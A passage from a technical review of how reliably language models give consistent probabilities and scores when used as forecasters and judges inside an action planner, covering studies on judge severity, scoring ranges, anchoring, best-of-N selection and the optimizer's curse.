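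Potash also did not ask the models how good any outcome would be, so the results don't show whether they would score actions consistently. The test would apply directly to a planner that asked for a probability instead of a score, such as the chance that an action finds the scissors within five minutes. A probability can replace the score in a search like this, but many goals have no single event that counts as success.

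### Earlier checks on forecasters

Researchers had already tested forecasts in this way, because it takes years to find out whether a long-range forecast was right. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by how much a trader could profit from it. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency. A trader could sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The paper's actual measure assumes that prices move as the trader buys and sells, which makes it stricter about probabilities near 0 and 1.

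Paleka and colleagues' ten checks include the law of total probability. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed that check on 45% to 47% of the sets of questions. A failure meant an inconsistency at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol had a residual above 0.5 in only 2 of 130 cases. Models have probably improved a great deal, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Paleka and colleagues asked about real future events, and their prompts contained no records from which to calculate an answer.

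Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the forecasts with a program that asked a model several related questions, then moved its answers to the nearest set of probabilities that left a trader no profit. This made forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but it did not reliably help on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate. They also point out that a forecaster could pass several checks, including the law of total probability, by answering 50% to every question.

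### Reconciling related forecasts

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) explains why such repairs are difficult. A model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. But we can't tell from the two numbers which one is wrong.

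The smallest change that restores consistency is to set both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, this improves both forecasts. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and the repair spoils it. (The total squared error of the pair still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, because the second forecast improves by more than the first worsens.)

Their method uses the reasons behind each forecast to revise it. A language model first writes questions related to the original one, such as its opposite or a full set of alternative outcomes. A forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search answers each question separately and explains its answer. A smaller model then reads all the forecasts and explanations together and revises the probabilities. Yuan and colleagues trained this smaller model to be accurate and consistent, and to stay close to the original forecasts.

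On questions from mid-2026, the method reduced inconsistency by 82% to 90%, depending on the measure. It also reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, by 9.3%. Without the explanations, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%.

The gain in accuracy does not seem to come from consistency. When Yuan and colleagues trained without the reward for consistency, the Brier score fell by 9.7%, about as much as with it, but much more inconsistency remained. Their full method improves both accuracy and consistency, but making a model's forecasts agree would not by itself make them much more accurate.

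They also averaged ten runs of the original forecaster. This cut the error by 76% for an event and its opposite, but by only 21% for sets of three or more alternatives. The probabilities in such a set should add up to 1, but their sum was typically off by about 0.47 before averaging and 0.42 after, so most of that error was persistent.

The method would need an extension to work for a planner that uses hypotheses. It handles opposites, full sets of alternatives, and events that imply one another, so it could make the probabilities of the hypotheses add up to 1. But it has no rule that connects those probabilities with conditional probabilities.

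### When the supposition is hard to believe

A conditional score should not depend on how likely the hypothesis is, but a model's score may. For example, a model that assigns a low probability to "the forks are in the bedroom" might rate searching the bedroom as less useful, even when instructed to assume that they are there.

PCE's rule would then count plausibility twice, since it multiplies gain by likelihood. For example, if cost is ignored, a leaf with a likelihood of 0.6 and a gain of 0.4 scores 0.24, and loses to a leaf with a likelihood of 0.3 and a gain of 0.9, which scores 0.27. If doubt about the second leaf's hypothesis lowers that leaf's gain to 0.7, its score falls to 0.21 and it loses, even though its low likelihood already reflects that doubt.

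In a full decision table, deducting the same amount from every score under an unlikely hypothesis would not change how the actions rank. If the evaluator instead shrinks the scores under each hypothesis in proportion to its probability, an agent that assigns two hypotheses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 will act as though they were 0.84 and 0.16.

No published experiment appears to test language models for this directly. The closest is *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025), which gave four open models short scenarios, each followed by a supposition and an outcome, such as "Suppose Mark is wearing socks" and "His TV will be working". The models rated how likely the outcome was, from 0 to 100. The scenarios include both likely and unlikely suppositions, as such a test requires. But the main analysis concerns how the models judge whole "if" sentences, and it does not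 isolate the effect of how likely the supposition is.

Orth and colleagues found that the form of the question affects how models answer. When models rated the sentence "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working", most of them rated it lower because socks have nothing to do with televisions, even though the TV probably works. A designer who wants a conditional probability should therefore state the supposition and the outcome separately.

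*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) estimated conditional probabilities from the internal activity of 12 open models and found the probabilities roughly coherent. These results can't settle the question either, because the paper used only suppositions that the models did not already disbelieve. Its method also lowers the estimate as the supposition becomes less likely, because it puts the chance that the supposition is false into a separate "neither true nor false" category.

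Indirect evidence is mixed. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave models documents containing altered facts and found that they adopted a false figure less often the more unrealistic it was. GPT-4o accepted a maximum dose of 45 mg for a drug whose real limit is 30 mg, but it ignored a document that gave the limit as 300 mg. However, the models had to say what was true, so it was sensible to doubt the second document, whereas an evaluator that has been told to suppose something has no reason to doubt it.

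Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, found almost the opposite. They replaced the treatments in reports of real medical trials with something absurd or dangerous, such as a bowling ball or mustard gas. When asked what the trials implied, nine models mostly drew the conclusion that the original trial supported. Without the reports, the models were more likely to answer that they were uncertain. Reasoning from stated evidence is closer to reasoning from a supposition than ClashEval's task is, so this result is some evidence that models can set implausibility aside. That behavior is desirable in conditional scoring, although it is alarming in medical advice.

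Studies of logical reasoning suggest that the problem may be smaller in stronger models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares models' accuracy on arguments whose logic agrees with common sense and on arguments whose logic conflicts with it. Accuracy on the conflicting arguments was 10.8 percentage points lower on average across 14 models, but only 1.4 points lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, *DERELAB* (2026), which tests how models revise a belief when new evidence contradicts it, reports a significant bias towards the old belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task.

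Models could also make the opposite error and state a higher probability for an outcome because it is attractive. PCE's rule would then count gain twice. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probability of success in everyday situations and, separately, the probability of failure. It classifies 14 as optimistic and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as pessimistic. The bias disappeared when the question stated the base rate.

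But their score can't identify optimism. It adds the two answers and subtracts 100, so a model that gives success 55% and failure 55% scores +10, even though it rates them equally likely. A model that gives success 80% and failure 20% scores zero, even if that forecast is too optimistic. The results are good evidence that models' answers about opposite outcomes often fail to add up to 100% when the models have no figures to work from, but weak evidence that the models favour good outcomes.

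A researcher could easily turn Potash's plant question into a direct test by adding more mistakes to the Gazette's track record and changing nothing else. The Gazette would then be less likely to be careful, but the probability of closure if it is careful would still be 0.114, because the track record is only evidence of what kind of source it is. If the model's answer to the conditional question changed, the plausibility of the Gazette being careful would be affecting that answer. The researcher could then ask how good it would be for the clothing firm to switch suppliers, again supposing that the Gazette is careful. That rating should not change either.

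## How model judges' scores shift with context

Potash's test covers probabilities, but a planner like PCE also uses a model to rate how good each action would be. Nobody appears to have checked whether the model applies the same standard to those ratings across hypotheses. The closest evidence comes from research on language models used as judges to score essays, summaries and chatbot answers. Researchers can have a judge score the same text in different contexts, such as with different scoring instructions, and measure how much the score changes.

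### Twelve raters and 977 essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model marked every essay three times, on five skills worth up to 200 points each. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, writing down the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data.

The main measure is severity, or how harshly a rater scores in general. In raw points, it is the average difference between a model's totals and the human totals for the same essays. On a 1,000-point scale, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human totals and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points.

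Sunkavalli also estimated severity with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It describes the odds that a rater gives mark $k$ instead of the mark just below it:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the essay's quality, $\alpha$ is the rater's severity, $\delta$ is the skill's difficulty, $\rho$ is any effect of marking the essay a first, second or third time, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to reach mark $k$. Raising $\alpha$ by 1 divides the odds of the higher mark by about 2.7. The twelve models spanned 2.72 units of $\alpha$ and ranked in the same order as they did in raw points.

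A common check on a judge is its correlation with human marks, which ignores any constant that the judge adds. All twelve models scored between 0.47 and 0.56 on this check, so it barely revealed the 219-point spread. Trained people differ much less: in a second collection, of 1,400 English essays, two people had marked each essay, and their average severity differed by at most 1% of the range. The harshest and most lenient of eleven models differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will naturally spread more than two, but when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

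For a planner, severity is an offset error, which matters mainly when each action has a score under only one hypothesis.

### When the rubric or the model changes

The models' severity changed with the rubric. Eleven of them marked 125 of the ENEM essays again, giving a single overall mark out of 1,000 instead of five separate marks. Depending on the model, severity moved by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks in one direction and up to 0.41 in the other. Based on Sunkavalli's other figures, one standard deviation is about 180 points, so the largest shifts are roughly 140 and 75 points.

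The larger shift would be an offset of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the scissors example with one score per action, adding 0.14 to the study column would cut *a*'s lead from 0.10 to 0.03. Some of the shift may not be error, because an overall mark may rightly weigh qualities that the five skills leave out. Sunkavalli labels this comparison exploratory.

Updating a model also changed its scores. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5, the average score fell by 133 points, or 13% of the scale. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave scores 125 points higher than Nova Lite's. All five pairs of versions differed by more than chance would explain, though the smallest difference was 19 points. Sunkavalli used the models through an online service, so changes in the service's software could explain part of each shift.

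An update to the judge would be harmless if the planner then rescored its whole table. If the planner instead kept its old scores and added a new action, that action would score about 0.13 lower under every hypothesis because the updated judge is harsher. This error shifts a row (one action) rather than a column (one hypothesis), so it would not cancel even in a full table.

### Severity that depends on the essay

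On the ENEM essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 points below for the strongest fifth. The models appear to use a narrower range than people do, but some of this difference comes from chance in the human marks. The weakest fifth will include essays that a person marked too low by chance, and even a perfect judge would score those higher.

Sunkavalli removed this effect for the English essays by grouping them according to one person's marks and comparing the models' marks with the other person's. All eleven models still narrowed the range on two of the four sets. They did not narrow it on the third set and tended to stretch it on the fourth. A judge that narrowed the range under one hypothesis and stretched it under another could mislead a planner even with a full table.

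Sunkavalli also divided the variation in the ENEM marks among its sources. The last column below is the square root of each variance.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Typical size in points |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% | 117 |
| Severity of the judge | 16.7% | 64 |
| Particular pairs of judge and essay | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repeated marking | 7.8% | 43 |
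| Differences between topics | 3.5% | 29 |
| Particular pairs of judge and topic | 1.0% | 16 |

The third line corresponds to interaction errors. A judge tends to mark a particular essay about 59 points higher or lower than its general severity predicts, and it does so each time it marks that essay.

Correcting the models' marks removed only part of their error. The root-mean-square error was 191 points without correction. It fell to 160 when each model's offset was estimated from 100 essays with human marks, and to 154 when a scale factor was estimated as well. The remaining error came largely from disagreements about particular essays. A planner would need actions of known value under each hypothesis to make the same correction. A simulator could supply these, but an office assistant probably could not.

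### Predictions that failed

Several of Sunkavalli's predictions failed, including the prediction that correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with people. A few judges swapped places in the ranking, but no more than would be expected by chance. The test could detect only changes above about 0.11 on its measure of agreement, so it could have missed smaller ones.

Sunkavalli also predicted "silent drift", in which an update changes a model's severity but not its agreement with human marks. However, agreement changed as well in four of the five pairs of versions. A user monitoring agreement would therefore have had some warning, but would not have known whether marks had become harsher or more lenient. The prediction that the best model would be as accurate as a second trained marker held on only one of the four English sets.

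The results for halo, where one overall impression influences the marks for separate skills, were inconclusive. The planned comparison suggested that the models showed at least as much halo as trained people. A later comparison, in which both marked the same English essays, found no sign that the models showed more. Asking for each skill's mark in a separate call roughly halved the models' halo, from 0.31 to 0.16 on the study's measure.

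PCE's evaluator rates likelihood, gain and cost in one call, so a halo effect could be one way that plausibility counts twice. A designer could ask for all the gains in one call and all the likelihoods in another, which would separate the two ratings but still let the model compare the leaves.

### The range of scores on offer

The scoring range also affects a judge's scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the range and kept the answers, criteria and judge the same. They tried thirteen ranges, including 0 to 5, 0 to 100 and 0.74 to 1.48, then converted all the scores to a 100-point scale. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the judge, 14.2% of the converted scores differed from the 0-to-5 score by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. On a set of difficult user requests, the average converted score fell from 97.4 with the 0-to-5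 range to 89.9 with the 0.74-to-1.48 range.

The judge seems to favour round numbers even when the ends of the range aren't round. On a range of 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to only 80 out of 100. On a range of 0 to 5, it gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. Telling it to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer reduced the difference between the ranges. The share of 6.2-to-7.2 scores that differed by more than 10 points from the 0-to-5 result fell from 65% to 3% for mathematics answers, but only from 97% to 72% for the difficult user requests.

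Open-ended judgments are generally less stable. Kim and colleagues found differences above 10 points in 19.9% of scores where the judge had to weigh several qualities, compared with 11.8% where an answer was either right or wrong. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on ranges of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement between the ranges (intraclass correlation) averaged about 0.95 for tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but 0.74 for open-ended answers. Rating how much an action would help is probably closer to the open-ended tasks.

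A planner will normally use the same scoring range under every hypothesis, so these differences between ranges would not by themselves favour one hypothesis. If scores cluster near the top of the range, though, they could still distort the choice of action, because the gaps between actions' scores shrink under any hypothesis that makes most actions good.

### Scores already in the prompt

One way to make a judge's scores more consistent is to show it an example that already has a score. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on 1,753 questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and its choice counted as right if the correct answer scored higher than the other three. Before each answer, the prompt showed a different question with an answer and its score.

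| Example in the prompt | Right choices, one call | Right choices, average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| A bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another subject | 72.4% | 81.7% |

The gains with one call are small, given that the baseline is uncertain by about 2 points, and they disappear with eight calls. Lail and Markham conclude that the example mostly reduces noise, which averaging over calls already does.

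Lail and Markham's test cannot show whether the example made the judge harsher or more lenient. All four answers to a question appeared with the same example, so an equal shift in their scores would not change which one scored highest. A planner could also show the same example under every hypothesis to try to hold the judge to one standard. It is an open question whether this works, because Lail and Markham measured the judge's choices within each question, not the level of its scores across questions.

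Mentioning a score in the prompt can shift the level of a model's scores. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave eight models the same 20 texts to score from 0 to 5. In one version, they added to the prompt that the text was a revision of an earlier attempt that had received a low score, which they had picked at random. The average score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 0.71 and that from GPT-4.1 by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B barely changed. A warning to disregard the added information did not reduce the fall in scores for the one model and task tested, though it improved accuracy in a separate test on sorting industry data into categories.

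The fall also depended on the kind of text, averaging 0.34 across the models for factual answers and 0.05 for code reviews. The same misleading line could therefore change the gaps between actions' scores even if it appeared in every prompt. An agent that replans often could cause this problem by leaving old scores in the text that the evaluator reads.

### Using the judge's whole distribution

A judge that answers "4" may have been close to answering "5", or close to "3". Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, keep this information by reading the probability that the model assigns to each possible score and taking the average:

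$$S = \sum_j s_j\,P(s_j)$$

TrustJudge averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns probability 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, the result is 4.4. If the remaining 0.4 is on a score of 3 instead, the result is 3.6. Taking the most likely score would give 4 both times. TrustJudge also has the model score on a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5, and converts the result back.

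Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge's scores for two answers conflicted with its verdict when it compared them directly. With Llama 3.1 70B, conflicts fell from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%, and with GPT-4o from 28.0% to 22.6%. Some of this improvement probably comes from breaking ties, because equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner.

For PCE, an average of this kind would soften the jump when a gain rating changes from 3 to 4 and make scores more repeatable. In Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, even the steadiest of twelve older open models gave its most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time over ten runs. Reading the probabilities directly avoids that randomness. But if a hypothesis makes the judge harsher, the whole distribution of ratings moves down, and the average moves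 with it. TrustJudge therefore removes rounding and some noise, but not this offset. Wang and colleagues did not test whether scores stay the same when the context changes.

### Why repeatable scores can be inconsistent

Researchers often measure repeatability by comparing the variation between items with the variation between repeated scores of the same item. Sunkavalli uses

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}/k}$$

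where $k$ is the number of scores averaged. The average variances for the twelve models are 13,716 between essays and 1,877 between repeats, which give 0.88 for one score and 0.96 for the average of three. Severity does not appear in the formula, because adding a constant to every score leaves both variances unchanged. If a new rubric lowered every mark by 140 points, repeatability would be just as high under the new rubric as under the old one.

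Making a judge almost perfectly repeatable doesn't necessarily make it more consistent. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero removed 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the model, but changed severity by no more than 9 points.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found the same gap when they presented each pair of answers in both orders. A fair judge would choose each position about half the time, but the small open model Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 62%. Both had a repeatability above 0.95, but as Norman and colleagues point out, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no position bias.

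### From rubrics to hypotheses

None of these experiments had a judge score actions under competing hypotheses. Inferring how a model would behave across hypotheses from how it behaves across rubrics or collections of essays relies on an analogy with weak points.

A planner usually keeps its instructions fixed and changes only the supposed facts. This is more like changing the essay topic in Sunkavalli's study than changing the rubric. A judge's severity relative to the other judges typically varied by only 16 points between the eight topics, so if hypotheses behave like topics, the offsets between them may be small. However, that figure would not include the effect of a topic that made every judge harsher. That effect would be part of the 29 points for differences between topics, mixed with real differences in essay quality. An unlikely or unpleasant hypothesis might also affect a judge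 more than an essay topic does.

The analogy is weaker still because PCE rates all the leaves in one call, so the ratings share the same model version, instructions and range of scores. The experiments are more relevant to a planner that scores each hypothesis in a separate call, especially if the prompts differ in more than the hypothesis.

Sunkavalli also limited each answer to 100 tokens, and Lail and Markham turned reasoning off, so the judges had little chance to reason before scoring. In Kim and colleagues' tests, stronger judges were generally less sensitive to the range of scores. Differences exceeded 10 points in 12.7% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Current models that reason before scoring may be more consistent than these results suggest.

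A judge's score should stay stable when context is irrelevant, but it should change when a hypothesis changes an action's real value. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests judges with edits that should alter a verdict and edits that should not. Judges that averaged 0.945 out of 1 for stability under irrelevant edits scored only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones.

The analogy with essays would be much weaker if a judge scored equally good actions the same under different hypotheses, apart from variation between repeats, and still lowered the score when a hypothesis made an action useless. If the scores for equally good actions differed by more than the variation between repeats, the planner would have a measured error to correct and would no longer need to rely on evidence from essays.

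## Choosing the best of several answers by score

Many systems use a judge's scores to pick one answer out of several. A chatbot can write four replies to a request, have a judge score each one, and send the reply with the highest score. Similarly, a planner can take the highest-scoring action. Landesberg (2026) shows in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that a judge whose scores correlate well with trusted reference scores can still choose poorly among the answers.

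### What all the answers to a prompt share

Landesberg took 5,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Meta's Llama models, and each answer had a reference score between 0 and 1. GPT-5 scored the answers one at a time, from 0 to 100.

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. To find out how useful they were for choosing, Landesberg calculated the recovery rate, the share of the possible gain over random choice that a judge achieves:

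$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's pick} - \text{random pick}}{\text{best answer} - \text{random pick}}$$

Each term is an average reference score. Suppose four answers score 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick would score 0.74 on average and a perfect pick 0.90, so a judge whose picks averaged 0.82 would recover about half of the possible gain over random choice. GPT-5 recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% expected from random choice.

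The reason becomes clear when we split each score into two parts. For answer $i$ to prompt $x$,

$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

where $\mu_x$ is the average score of all the answers to that prompt and $\varepsilon_{x,i}$ is how far this answer lies above or below it. Adding 10 to $\mu_x$ raises all four answers equally and leaves the same one on top, just as an offset error leaves the choice unchanged in a full decision table. Only $\varepsilon_{x,i}$ affects the pick.

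The overall correlation of 0.47 reflects both differences between prompts and differences between answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so much of the correlation comes from both sets of scores tending to be higher on the same prompts. Landesberg calculated the within-prompt correlation by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores, and it was only 0.27.

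Five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, showed the same gap, but some of them chose much better.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 has a higher overall correlation than GPT-4.1-mini but a lower within-prompt correlation, so a developer could rank the two judges differently depending on which correlation they used.

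Easy cases can also make a judge look better than it is. Landesberg had a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart. Someone designing a planner could likewise overrate an evaluator by testing it on lists padded with pointless actions, such as searching a cupboard the robot has just emptied.

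### Ties

GPT-5 could score an answer with any whole number from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 of them. About 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt got the same score. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score on 99% of prompts, so the final choice was partly random.

The small number of score levels, which Landesberg blames, seems to be only part of the problem. With the judge's noise held fixed, rounding to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Twenty levels are nearly enough if a judge spreads its scores across them, so GPT-5 probably put similar answers into only a few of the levels. Rounding to five levels lowered recovery to 40.8%, which is a bigger concern for PCE, whose evaluator rates gain from 1 to 5.

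Averaging five scores for each answer cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% of prompts. But accuracy in the same sample rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking the ties helped little in identifying the best answer. Landesberg also simulated rescoring only the top two answers when their scores were close, which reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

### Comparing answers directly

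A judge that gives two answers the same score may still pick one as better when it compares them directly. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly instead of scoring them separately, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference scores did not. In direct comparison, GPT-5 almost always chose a winner in these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so its separate scores evidently left out information it had about which answer was better.

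The advantage disappeared in a stricter test, where the judge had to choose from four answers by comparing all six possible pairs.

| Test | Judge | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Four answers, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Four answers, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparing all the pairs also used more than twice as much text. Landesberg concludes that comparisons help only when the judge makes them accurately enough for the task. The 7,000 pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which are easy to judge and raise the recovery figures. The four-answer tests are small, and the GPT-5 test is unusual because GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8%, compared with 21.0% in the main study. That left much less for direct comparison to add.

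Other studies also disagree about direct comparison. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) reports that a judge identified the better of two programming solutions 86% of the time when comparing them and 59% when scoring them separately. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ran knockout tournaments between eight solutions to the same mathematics, chess or general-knowledge problem. In each match, five judges compared the two solutions, each on one aspect, such as logical soundness. This method beat separate approval votes on the same aspects in all 15 combinations of model and task. But when the judges were asked only which solution was better, the tournament did worse than the separate votes in nine of the ten combinations tested. A planner that compares actions should probably ask about something specific, such as which action would leave fewer objects to find.

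The study closest to planning is *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* by Li, Shi and colleagues (2026). They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to choose tools, web-page elements and other actions for an agent. On one set of function choices, scoring all the options together gave 93.4% accuracy, against 91.1% for scoring each option separately. On another set of choices, separate scoring was more accurate, at 62.6% against 41.6%, partly because joint scoring was sensitive to the order of the options.

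A compromise is to score a few answers at a time. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026), two small open models chose among 128 of their own solutions to each problem. They scored the solutions in random groups of four, with new groups in each round. On mathematics and puzzles, this method picked correct solutions up to 7 percentage points more often than the best alternative. On programming problems, all methods peaked at about the same accuracy, and groups of eight increased the errors that persisted across repeated scoring. PCE's evaluator may rate up to eight leaves in one call.

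When a planner compares two actions under the same hypothesis, any offset cancels out because both actions share it. But, as with DeLLMa's rankings, the comparison doesn't show how much better the preferred action is.

### From prompts to hypotheses

A hypothesis can serve the same function as a prompt. Suppose the scissors are either somewhere in the house or at a neighbour's, and an evaluator scores three actions.

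| Action | True value if in the house | Score if in the house | True value if at the neighbour's | Score if at the neighbour's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *b* | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *c* | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The correlation between scores and true values is 0.86 over all six cells, but the evaluator ranks the actions in the reverse of their true order under both hypotheses. A planner that used these scores would choose *c*, the worst action in either case. The correlation is high only because the scores reflect the obvious fact that the robot will do better if the scissors are in the house. To catch this failure, a designer would have to calculate the correlation, or the recovery rate, separately for each hypothesis.

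The shared part matters for PCE, which compares leaves across hypotheses. But Seo and colleagues pooled those leaves in their comparison with four experts, so the comparison can't show whether the evaluator would rank several actions correctly under one hypothesis.

Developers sometimes correct a judge's scores with a curve fitted to reference scores. If the curve always rises, it can't change which answer to a prompt scores highest, except by creating or breaking ties. Landesberg fitted such curves for all five judges in the table above. On average, the overall correlation rose by about 23% and recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. A curve could help a planner more, because a planner adds scores across hypotheses, and the curve can correct the gaps between those scores. It would not help in the scissors example, where *c* would still score highest under both hypotheses.

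### The optimizer's curse

The highest-scoring action tends to be overrated, even when the judge has no bias. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and the judge independently scores each at either 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Each score is right on average. But the higher of the two is 0.6 in three cases out of four, so the winner's score averages 0.55. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

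The overestimate is largest when the options are close in value. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. If all three are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate is 0.54 and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the overestimate is 0.07 and the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time.

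Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for a similar case. They studied programs in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test questions. If $K$ candidates have true values with standard deviation $s$, and each score has its own random error with standard deviation $e$, the best score is too high on average by

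$$(1-h)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad h=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

Here $h$ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average of the highest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The formula assumes normal distributions and leaves out any error that all the candidates share, which averages zero if the test questions are new.

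If $s$ and $e$ are both 0.1, then $\sigma$ is 0.14 and $h$ is 0.5. With four actions, the winner's score is too high by 0.5 × 0.14 × 1.03 = 0.07. With sixteen, it is too high by 0.13.

Hu and Tang's programs showed how large the effect can be. With 16 test questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on 600 others. With 256 test questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. These differences also include the effect of reusing the same questions in every round, which the formula doesn't cover.

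If all the scores are equally noisy, the highest one is still the best bet, so the overestimate does not change which action the planner should pick. It matters when the planner compares the winner's score with something else, such as the cost of acting at all. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes another case, in which an agent will learn which of several situations it is in before it chooses. An analyst who values the agent's plan by averaging the estimates for the best-looking option in each situation will overvalue it.

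A robot deciding whether to ask where the scissors are before it acts can overvalue asking because of random errors in its scores. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses and two actions, each worth 0.5 under either hypothesis, so asking is useless. The robot scores each action under each hypothesis, and each of the four scores is 0.4 or 0.6 at random. If it asks first, it can pick the action with the higher score under the true hypothesis, and that score averages 0.55. If it acts without asking, it averages each action's two scores and picks the action with the higher result, which averages 0.5375. Asking therefore looks better by 0.0125 on average.

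### Fresh scores and shrunken scores

One remedy is to score the winner again and ignore its first score. The second score has new random errors, so it is not too high on average. When Hu and Tang tested the original and final instructions on 64 new questions, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared and the typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which was still about as large as a typical gain. Rescoring can improve the choice itself only if the planner rescores several leading actions and compares them again.

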